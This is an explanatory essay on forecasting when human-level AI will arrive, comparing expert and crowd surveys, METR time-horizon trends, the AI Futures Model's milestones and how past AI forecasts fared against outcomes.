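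Forecasters on Metaculus also estimated the time between a weakly general system and the first superintelligent one. In mid-2026 their median was 28 months, with a middle range from about eight months to almost ten years. Anyone who planned to treat the weaker system as a warning would therefore have had to prepare for widely different amounts of notice.

### Fifty-nine people who work on AI risk

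In February 2026, attendees of a conference for leaders in the field of existential risk answered a survey before the event. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the results for the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. As in the AI Impacts surveys, automation only had to be feasible.

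The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Among the 48 who answered a second question, the median date for a 25% chance was 2030. The middle half of the 50% dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and even the latest 50% date, 2045, was earlier than the LEAP experts' median. Some respondents said they gave later dates because of physical jobs, in one case by one to three years.

Several readers objected to the sample because people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety. One reader complained of an echo chamber, in which organisers invite people partly for their views, have them read memos by prominent members of the same circle and then poll them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The reader was mainly concerned about the questions on how to spend money, but the complaint also applies to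 the forecast dates for AGI, because people who work closely together can share a view without reading any memos.

Respondents who gave earlier dates also tended to think extinction or permanent disempowerment more likely, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so the dates were not simply another measure of worry.

### How individuals revised their dates

In April 2026 one forecaster charted how individuals had revised their AGI forecasts, using people who had published at least two dated forecasts with some indication of their uncertainty. Tracking individuals avoids confusing changes of mind with changes in who is forecasting, which can also move a crowd forecast.

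In 2023 and 2024, most of the people on the chart moved their dates earlier. In 2025, most of those who revised their dates moved them later, including Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier, including the person who made the chart.

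The chart is rough. Its maker rounded the times of the forecasts to four dates, guessed some of the ranges and accepted definitions of AGI ranging from a superhuman coder to the automation of 99% of remote work. Someone who switched definitions could therefore appear to have changed their mind. The method also leaves out anyone who didn't publish a second forecast, which probably includes many people who think AGI is far off.

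Forecasters with consistent beliefs should not be able to predict which way they will next revise. If they expect to move their date earlier next month, they already have a reason to move it now. Moving dates later for a year and then earlier for several months could still be reasonable if progress was disappointing in 2025 and surprisingly fast in 2026. It could also mean that forecasters give too much weight to the latest news. The chart doesn't show which explanation is right, but the reversal is a reason not to treat the newest date as final.

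### Why the groups disagree

The table compares the overall chances each group gave. The LEAP dates include the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

| Group | Asked | Event | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI on sale outdoes leading professionals in non-physical work | About 2042 | About 2057 |
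| Metaculus forecasters | Mid-2026 | One system passes four tests | March 2028 | November 2030 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could automate over 90% of jobs | 2030 | 2033 |

Respondents to a survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* gave a median best guess of 2032, close to the earlier dates. A government that acts when forecasters see a 25% chance of human-level AI within five years would already have been preparing in mid-2026 if it followed Metaculus, but would wait until about 2037 if it followed LEAP's experts and their forecasts never changed.

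Different definitions explain some of this gap. The Metaculus event is easier than LEAP's because a system could pass the Metaculus tests without being able to hold down an office job. It is less clear whether the safety leaders' event is also easier. LEAP's covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and the last few could take a long time, but the safety leaders' includes physical work and sets a lower maximum cost. Definitions alone are unlikely to explain the difference between 2033 and 2057.

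Two older forecasts disagreed even though they used the same definition. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave general AI, on the Metaculus definition, a 25% chance by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent track records, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. Part of the difference is due to timing, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and Samotsvety's own 2022 forecast had given later dates. But Samotsvety's members had also engaged with AI much more deeply than the superforecasters had. They may have known more, or people who already expect a lot from AI may be more likely to study it.

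Timing explains much less of the difference in 2026. LEAP's experts answered in the spring, and within a few months Metaculus forecasters were giving a date more than twenty years earlier than theirs. Professional background doesn't seem to explain much either. In LEAP's first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers made very similar forecasts. If working in AI gave people a decisive advantage, the industry group's forecasts should have stood out. This is weak evidence, though, because only 20 of the 76 people in that group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

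That leaves self-selection as a likely cause of much of the gap. LEAP invited people for their standing in their fields and paid them to answer, while Metaculus relies on people who like forecasting AI enough to do it unprompted. LEAP's panel is therefore probably more representative of informed opinion as a whole. Its dates aren't necessarily more accurate, though, because the people who choose to follow AI closely may understand it best.

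Incentives matter most for company leaders, who were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029 when LEAP began. They raise money on the promise of AI, but they also see new systems first, and 80,000 Hours judges that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress. People who have built careers on AI risk have a weaker incentive to predict early dates. Academics may have an incentive to avoid early dates, because they could look foolish if the prediction turns out to be wrong.

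The groups also read one another's forecasts, and some people belong to more than one group. Lifland is a leader of Samotsvety, worked on the *AI 2027* forecasts and co-wrote the AI Futures Project's November update. Metaculus's page for its general AI question lists that update among the factors that might affect the date. LEAP plans to show its panellists how their forecasts compare with everyone else's.

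This reduces the value of large numbers. As *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes, the usual case for averaging a crowd assumes independent judgements. If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,900 people on Metaculus would be worth about two. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be near zero when so many forecasters are reacting to the same few reports. The similar dates from Metaculus and the AI safety leaders are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the two groups had worked separately.

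## Forecasts built from trends and models

Most of the forecasters described so far gave dates without showing how they reached them. Modellers start from something they can measure, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete. They estimate how fast it is growing and decide what level it must reach before human-level AI arrives. They then calculate the date, so readers who disagree with it can look for the assumption that produced it.

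### Counting the brain's computation

For several years the best-known model of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who circulated it as a draft report in 2020. She asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody could afford that much computation.

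Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra based her estimates on biology. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in the roughly 30 years (10⁹ seconds) it takes to grow up and learn a profession. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have done about 10⁴¹. Cotra made other estimates between these, based on how much training a neural network about as powerful as the brain might need. She weighted each estimate, then projected the price of computation, improvements in algorithms and growth in spending.

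The highest estimate of the computation needed for training is 10¹⁷ times the lowest. If the largest affordable training run grew tenfold every two years, it would pass the highest estimate 34 years after the lowest. The forecast therefore depended heavily on how much weight each estimate got, which Cotra chose using her own judgement. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, and that training one might take less computation.

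Companies have since trained single AI systems with more than 10²⁴ calculations without producing transformative AI, so the lowest estimate was too low for the methods they used. But this kind of forecasting model allows few such checks, because it measures what goes into an AI system rather than what the system can do.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon measures what AI can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster takes eight hours.

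METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and timed them. It took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. AI models then attempted every task about eight times, and software marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For each AI, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)),

where *t* is the task's length for a human, *p* is the AI's chance of success, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals 50% at zero. An AI therefore has a 50% chance at a task of length *h*, and *h* is its 50% time horizon.

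For an AI with a 50% horizon of 15 hours and a *β* of 0.86 (using natural logarithms), the curve gives a 91% chance of success at a one-hour task, 80% at three hours and 23% at sixty. Its 80% horizon is three hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap would be narrower if an AI were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, a possibility discussed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon.

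AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do, so a three-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for three hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an AI with that horizon does not have a 50% chance on every three-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of an hour and a half to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

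The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 of the models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from changing the tasks, which lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days.

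By spring 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's test suite to measure. The Decoder reported that METR put the 50% horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that the suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR added much longer tasks for the new measurements that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

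### From a horizon to a date

To turn a horizon into a date, a modeller also needs a required horizon, the one at which AI could do the job in question. If the horizon is *h* now, the requirement is *H* and each doubling takes *d* months, the wait in months is

d × log₂(H / h).

Take an 80% horizon of three hours, which is about what the usual gap would imply for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Suppose that AI could replace programmers once it succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 667-fold, which takes about 9.4 doublings. That is 3.1 years at four months each and 5.5 years at seven. Other requirements give other dates:

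| Required horizon at 80% success | Doublings from 3 hours | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 11.0 | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 14.7 | 4.9 years | 8.6 years |

If the horizon doubles every four months, requiring AI to complete career-long tasks instead of month-long ones adds only three years to the wait, even though a career is nearly 500 times as long as a month. Extrapolating an exponential trend is attractive mainly because people can disagree enormously about the requirement and still get dates within a few years of each other. The doubling time matters about as much as the requirement, and a small error in it builds up with every doubling.

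In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used the same arithmetic to project that AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the working week given for GPT-6 Astra means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, AI will reach the one-month horizon around the middle of 2027.

### The AI Futures Model

A fixed doubling time leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, built its AI Futures Model partly to account for this possibility.

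The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computation used to train an AI with the efficiency of the software. If a company trains its next AI with three times as much computation, and its new algorithms need only half as much to get the same result, effective compute rises sixfold. The model assumes that AI becomes more capable as effective compute grows.

At each point in the simulation, people and AI write code together. Their combined coding labour and the company's computing power determine how many experiments the company can run. How much it learns from them depends on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments. What it learns makes the software more efficient. This raises effective compute and produces better AI, which then does more of the research. Meanwhile, the company buys more chips.

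The first milestone is the automated coder. The company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the original model, each forecaster chose the time horizon required for this milestone, and the model calculated how much effective compute AI would need to reach that horizon.

An automated coder may still choose experiments badly. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, requires research taste as well as coding skill. The milestones after that are top-expert-dominating AI and then superintelligence, which is far better than the best people at everything. How long these steps take depends on whether AI's growing contribution to research outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

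Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. A weakness in any link would slow the whole loop. Many economists have doubted the second link, because even with more researchers, experiments still need computing power. Davidson argues that AI has already sped up progress about twofold without hitting that limit, which rules out the strongest version of the objection. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

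The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the quantities they are unsure of, which gives a spread of dates. They then adjust the result for whatever they think the model omits, so the published dates reflect each forecaster's judgement as well as the model's calculations.

### The update of April 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

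They listed four reasons:

- They switched to METR's enlarged task suite.
- They added results for new models: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

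The simple formula shows roughly how much the last two changes matter. If the starting point is three hours and each doubling takes 5.5 months, lowering the requirement from three years to one saves nearly nine months. Cutting the doubling time to four months then saves another 14. Most of the change therefore came from a measured trend, but a good part came from one person's impression of one model.

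Kokotajlo and colleagues also looked at evidence outside the model. Nine months after its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Some researchers at AI companies were also still predicting automated research sooner than the forecasters did. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave these predictions only a little weight. They argued that if nobody at the companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so some people expecting one had to count slightly in its favour.

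### Coding speed-up and revenue

By August the group was less happy with the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough, so the group added two other ways to locate the milestone.

Its favourite uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1 and assume that this grows exponentially. If uplift is *u* now and an automated coder corresponds to *U*, the wait is

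d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)].

Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028 for the automated coder. In the full model the final uplift is 32 instead of 20, which would add less than four months.

The new method reduces uncertainty about the endpoint but adds some about the starting point, because the present uplift is much harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff gave answers that averaged 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a current uplift of 1.2 puts the automated coder in spring 2029, and 4 puts it in autumn 2027.

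The doubling time is also partly a guess. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and then, seven months later, an uplift of 4, which implies a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months out of respect for colleagues who thought progress had been slower.

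The other new method uses revenue. Until August, the leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points that AI gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters guessed how much revenue a company would have when it developed an automated coder, then looked up the corresponding score. But revenue can also rise because a company devotes more of its computing power to customers, even if its AI doesn't improve.

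Each forecaster gave the three methods weights and then adjusted the combined result. These were their dates for the automated coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

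Their medians are little more than two years apart, but their 90% dates are spread over four decades. Much of that disagreement comes from how far each of them trusts the model. Halstead's version put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 70%, which he thought overconfident and cut to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He did so because he had made the same adjustment to the group's previous model, and by August he thought his later date had been the better one.

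Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This is somewhat reassuring, but the methods are not very independent, because one person chose the inputs for all of them and they all rely on the same projection of effective compute. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, although Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model. They accept that they may have steered towards their existing views without noticing. In November, they moved their dates earlier again.

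### Faster or slower than exponential

These estimates are sensitive to whether the doubling time stays constant. If the time horizon first doubled in four months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, a one-year horizon would arrive in 2.1 years instead of 3.1. The doubling times would also add up to no more than 40 months, so the horizon would pass any length within that time and the choice of required horizon would hardly matter. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the one before, a one-year horizon would take 4.8 years.

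One argument for acceleration is that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. Each doubling of project length might likewise be easier than the last for an AI that had learned to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. But a longer project leaves more time for mistakes to build up, and developers get fewer chances to train AI on projects that long.

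METR fitted several curves to data on models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date), and there was no sign of a slowdown. But a curve that will bend later can look exponential for years, so the fit could not show whether the trend would continue.

Growth has since been faster than the old trend of doubling every seven months, which could mean either that it is continuously accelerating or that it sped up once. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 figures, favours the second explanation. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train AI by rewarding successful attempts, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing power. The November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no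 slowdown yet.

Some people who expected a sudden leap have also been wrong. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought 50% horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was a little over two hours, and horizons doubled about every 135 days that year.

### How good the measurements are

Very few people have done the longest tasks under METR's supervision. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had human completion times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

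ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. On an exponential trend, that is 1.2 doublings, or only about five months at the recent pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to faster people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

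Horizon estimates also depend on the statistical model used. METR (2026) found that most reasonable alternatives to its own would lower the 50% horizons of recent AI models, while many would raise their 80% horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that each doubling in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating to a horizon of a working year assumes that tasks longer than those in METR's suite follow the same pattern as shorter ones, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why they should.

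Critics have also asked whether the exponential trend is real. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's curve-fitting almost guarantees one, because each additional long task that a new model solves moves its horizon further along the line. Nguyen and Fithian, who don't dispute the exponential growth, have a good answer in their paper. The fitting doesn't use release dates, so it can't by itself force the horizons to rise steadily over time.

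Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Without such a scale, we can't say that AI is improving exponentially. This does not invalidate a forecast of when AI will complete year-long tasks, because that forecast is about tasks rather than general capability. But it removes one reason to trust the extrapolation, because a trend that is straight on one scale will be curved on another, and nobody can show which scale is the natural one.

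### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and software can check the answers. Most jobs are not like that. An employee has to find out what a client wants, work around colleagues' decisions and judge whether the result is any good.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the AI is working. AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but it improved about as fast on them as on tidier ones. They also tested AI on real jobs from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI's results were in line with the contractors' times. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer rather than someone who knows the project.

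METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to tasks outside software, including self-driving and using a computer. The horizons differed greatly between domains, but many of the trends were also exponential.

Some of the new tasks of November 2026 depended on judgement. AI models had to design evaluations for METR, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the AI Futures Model because its later milestones depend on taste, which is a form of judgement.

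In the same week, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives figures on its own staff's use of AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run OpenAI's models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such figures from OpenAI and Google with the METR trend. He used the Epoch index to estimate the 80% horizon of each company's model on METR's tasks. The estimates were 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times that in Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes.

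Naam lists three objections that readers raised: the Epoch index may be a poor way to estimate horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could badly distort an 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

Even if Naam's ratios are right, their effect on the forecasts depends on whether they stay the same. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay the date by 20 months at four months per doubling. A widening gap would mean AI is improving more slowly at real work than on the tests, and the delay would keep growing. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. But four months is a short period,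 and staff may give AI harder jobs as it improves, which would hold its success rate down.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project's defence of the time horizon as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up engineers, is a better reply to Naam, because engineers' working speed reflects the messy parts of their jobs. If AI were improving only at tidy tasks, uplift should stop growing once messy ones took up most of an engineer's day. Companies could check this by timing their engineers with and without AI every few months, rather than asking how much faster they feel.

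## How past forecasts compared with what happened

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of the dates they gave have passed without it. Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2030 or 2050, but forecasters have also made many smaller predictions, such as AI's scores on tests or AI companies' revenue, and a good number of these can now be checked. The early predictions that failed overestimated AI's progress, while most of the recent failures were underestimates.

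### Twenty years away, for sixty years

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these predictions to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. About a third of the dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. By 2012, 15 of the dates had passed without human-level AI. The time between prediction and predicted date was about the same for these failed predictions as for the others.

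One cynical explanation for the popularity of "about twenty years" is that it is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong during their career. Another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, fit the data poorly. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

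Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that their database had no column showing who was an expert. They had apparently used a column showing which predictions relied on expert authority, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. They accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 27% of AI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% of futurists' and 54% of those from people working specifically on AGI.

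The collection is also weaker evidence of overprediction than it seems. By 2012, the only predictions that could have been proved wrong were those that gave too early a date for human-level AI. A prediction of 2080 could not yet be tested. Most of the people in the database had chosen to make their predictions public, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts on AI and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll, which did not depend on people volunteering a prediction, hardly anyone expected human-level AI within ten years.

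Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason to distrust predicted dates for human-level AI. Experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but people who make these predictions get no such feedback. People who forecast next year's AI test scores do get it, so their forecasts should be more accurate.

### Superforecasters and the Mathematical Olympiad

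Between 2021 and 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI's scores on several benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts that AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was so high that it fell in "the far right tail" of what forecasters had thought possible. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. In the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

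A larger study had much the same result. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

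| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results came from better language models, so the mistakes were not independent. Anyone who underestimated how fast the models would improve was likely to be wrong about all four.

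The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. One plausible reason for the superforecasters' misses on AI is that they had built their records mostly on geopolitics, where predicting little change is usually right.

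Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, likewise found models more reliable than expert judgement. But the tournament's questions favoured the algorithm, since many were about things that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though still not clearly better than extending the trend.

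### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later. It got 421 responses, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes most of the respondents as junior. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did.

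| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
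| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because it combined two groups whose errors partly offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it.

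The least accurate benchmark forecasts were for Cybench, where respondents guessed too low. Some thought the test was hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because having models that were good at hacking would bring them unwelcome attention. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents guessed too high because they thought companies would work hard to raise their scores. Epoch AI finds their reasoning sound and is unsure why the score wasn't higher.

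Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had argued that AI would struggle to invent a truly new threat, and that seems to have been right. But a model could also be rated high for giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, and they underestimated how soon that would happen.

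Respondents were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure would have given too low a forecast, $19.2 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

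Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, between 85% and 87% of the ranges contained the answer, but for revenue only 58% did. These respondents were overconfident about revenue and slightly underconfident about the three tests.

Public concern was the only measure outside the benchmarks that respondents clearly overestimated. Some with especially high forecasts expected job losses and safety fears to alarm people during 2025. They were right about the technology, so even people who forecast AI progress well may misjudge when voters will start to worry.

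People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance could explain (*p* = 0.39). The benchmark results therefore support later dates as well as they support 2030, even though the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030.

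### The expert panel's misses

Several forecasts by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) became outdated within weeks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP surveyed experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast was a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the latest problems.

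The test was very small, though the result sounds like five years' progress in a few weeks. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The experts had still underestimated progress badly, but the jump in ability was smaller than it appears from the scores.

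Before the survey closed, METR's time horizon had already passed or come close to the panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was an hour and a half. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, with more than seven months of the year left, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes.

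Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, published a score sheet on 24 October 2026 that included his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which made him more optimistic than most of the panel. The top score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents, who answered months before Todd, had expected 40% by the end of 2025.

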